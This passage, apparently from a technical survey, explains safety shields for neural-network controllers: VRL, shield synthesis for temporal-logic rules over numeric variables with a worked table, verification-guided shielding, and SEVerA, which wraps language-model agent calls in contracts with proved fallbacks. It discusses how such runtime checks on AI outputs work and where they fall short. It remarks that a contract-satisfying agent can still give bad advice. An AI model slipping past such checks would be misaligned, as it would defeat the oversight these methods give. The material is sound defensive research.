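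VRL's main difficulty with obstacles is finding a program that does something more useful than drive away from them. A linear rule may not be able to steer around an obstacle and then reach a goal beyond it. The shield in the 2019 obstacle experiment needed just one linear rule, but that rule only had to keep the car safe.

Other safety rules depend on the past, such as "never turn left twice in a row". A set of unsafe positions cannot express this rule unless the state also records the last turn. Engineers write such rules in *linear temporal logic*, which adds words like "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. Earlier shields for this logic worked only with true-or-false variables. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) extends them to numeric variables, including those with infinitely many possible values.

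Their running example has an input $x$ from the environment and an output $y$ from the controller, both whole numbers. Two rules must always hold. If $x$ is below 10, the next $y$ must be above 9. If $x$ is 10 or more, the current $y$ must be at most $x$.

| Step | Input $x$ | Controller's $y$ | Requirement at this step | Shield's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 6 | $y \le 15$ | Allow |
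| 2 | 15 | 5 | $y \le 15$ | Allow |
| 3 | 7 | 13 | none | Allow |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | $y > 9$ | Allow |
| 5 | 10 | 11 | $y > 9$ and $y \le 10$ | Replace 11 with 10 |

Rodríguez and colleagues sort the infinitely many possible inputs into finitely many groups, according to which comparisons the controller can still make true or false. This example has three groups: numbers up to 8, the number 9, and numbers from 10 upwards. Standard software then solves the finite problem, and a constraint solver turns its answer back into an actual number at run time.

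They prove that the controller and shield together never break the rules, whatever the controller does. Their simpler version can intervene needlessly, because it follows one strategy and rejects any output that makes different comparisons true than the strategy's own choice does. At $x = 15$, for instance, the strategy might choose a $y$ above 9, and the shield would replace the controller's output of 5 even though it is harmless. A more flexible version accepts every output that still allows the rules to hold in future.

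The method requires a type of arithmetic in which a solver can always decide the relevant questions, and rules that some controller can satisfy. Each comparison involves values from a single time step, so the rules cannot directly describe how a physical machine moves, such as how a pendulum's next angle depends on its current one. The method is therefore better suited to rules about inputs and commands than to the motion problems VRL was designed for.

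### Turning the shield off where the network is safe

*Verification-guided shielding* combines a shield with direct verification of the network to avoid unnecessary work. A verifier first looks for regions where it can prove all the network's actions safe. The shield then operates only outside these regions.

The benefit of turning a shield off in verified regions depends on the shield. If the verifier uses a VRL shield's own invariant to define a safe action, the shield would not have intervened in those regions anyway, so turning it off saves only computing time. That time was at most 9% of the running time on the seven 2019 systems whose shields never intervened.

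Aegis could benefit more from a proof that the network is safe in some region. Its fixed threshold also blocks harmless actions, and the proof would make those interventions unnecessary in that region.

However, the proof has to cover the network, which is the difficulty VRL was designed to avoid. The verifier needs the network's weights, and the computation can grow exponentially as it splits the state space into smaller regions. As with a repaired controller, any retraining requires a new proof.

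### Images and language-model agents

VRL still cannot handle networks that control a machine from camera images. A small greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels contains 7,056 numbers. A linear program over these pixels would have about as many weights, but a degree-4 certificate would have about 100 trillion coefficients.

A more powerful solver alone would not fix this. VRL also needs a formula for the next state and a definition of the unsafe states, and nobody can write either in terms of pixels. The next image depends on things the current one does not show, such as how fast a car is moving or what is behind a parked van. "The car hits a pedestrian" is a clear condition on positions but corresponds to no simple condition on pixel brightness.

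An engineer can let the network read images while the shield reads a few measured quantities, such as position and speed. If sensors measure these directly, VRL works as before. If another neural network has to estimate them from the image, the safety proof also depends on the size of its errors. In the scalar system, a fallback that acts on an estimate $\hat s$ with an error of at most 0.1 gives

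$$s' = 1.1s - 0.3\hat s,$$

which differs from the usual $0.8s$ by at most 0.03. That is easy to tolerate, but someone must first show that the error never exceeds 0.1, in any weather or light. Bastani avoids the problem by assuming accurate perception, and Shi and colleagues leave images and video to future work.

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks by writing text and calling software tools, usually lack both a transition model and a formal definition of the unsafe states. No equation predicts how a customer will reply, and "give bad advice" is not a set of states that a solver can check. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore verifies the program around the language model. Each call to the model has a contract, such as "return only a tool call that the airline's refund policy permits". If an output breaks the contract, the program calls the model again, and after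 repeated failures it uses a fallback that a verifier has already proved correct. The verifier also proves that, if every call satisfies its contract, the whole program meets its specification. In an airline customer-service test, an agent built this way on a small open model broke no policy rules and completed 52.6% of the tasks. Like VRL's guarantee for every state in its invariant, this guarantee covers untested inputs, because neither proof depends on how the network behaved on a sample. But it covers only what people have managed to write as a formal check, so an agent can satisfy every contract and still give bad advice.
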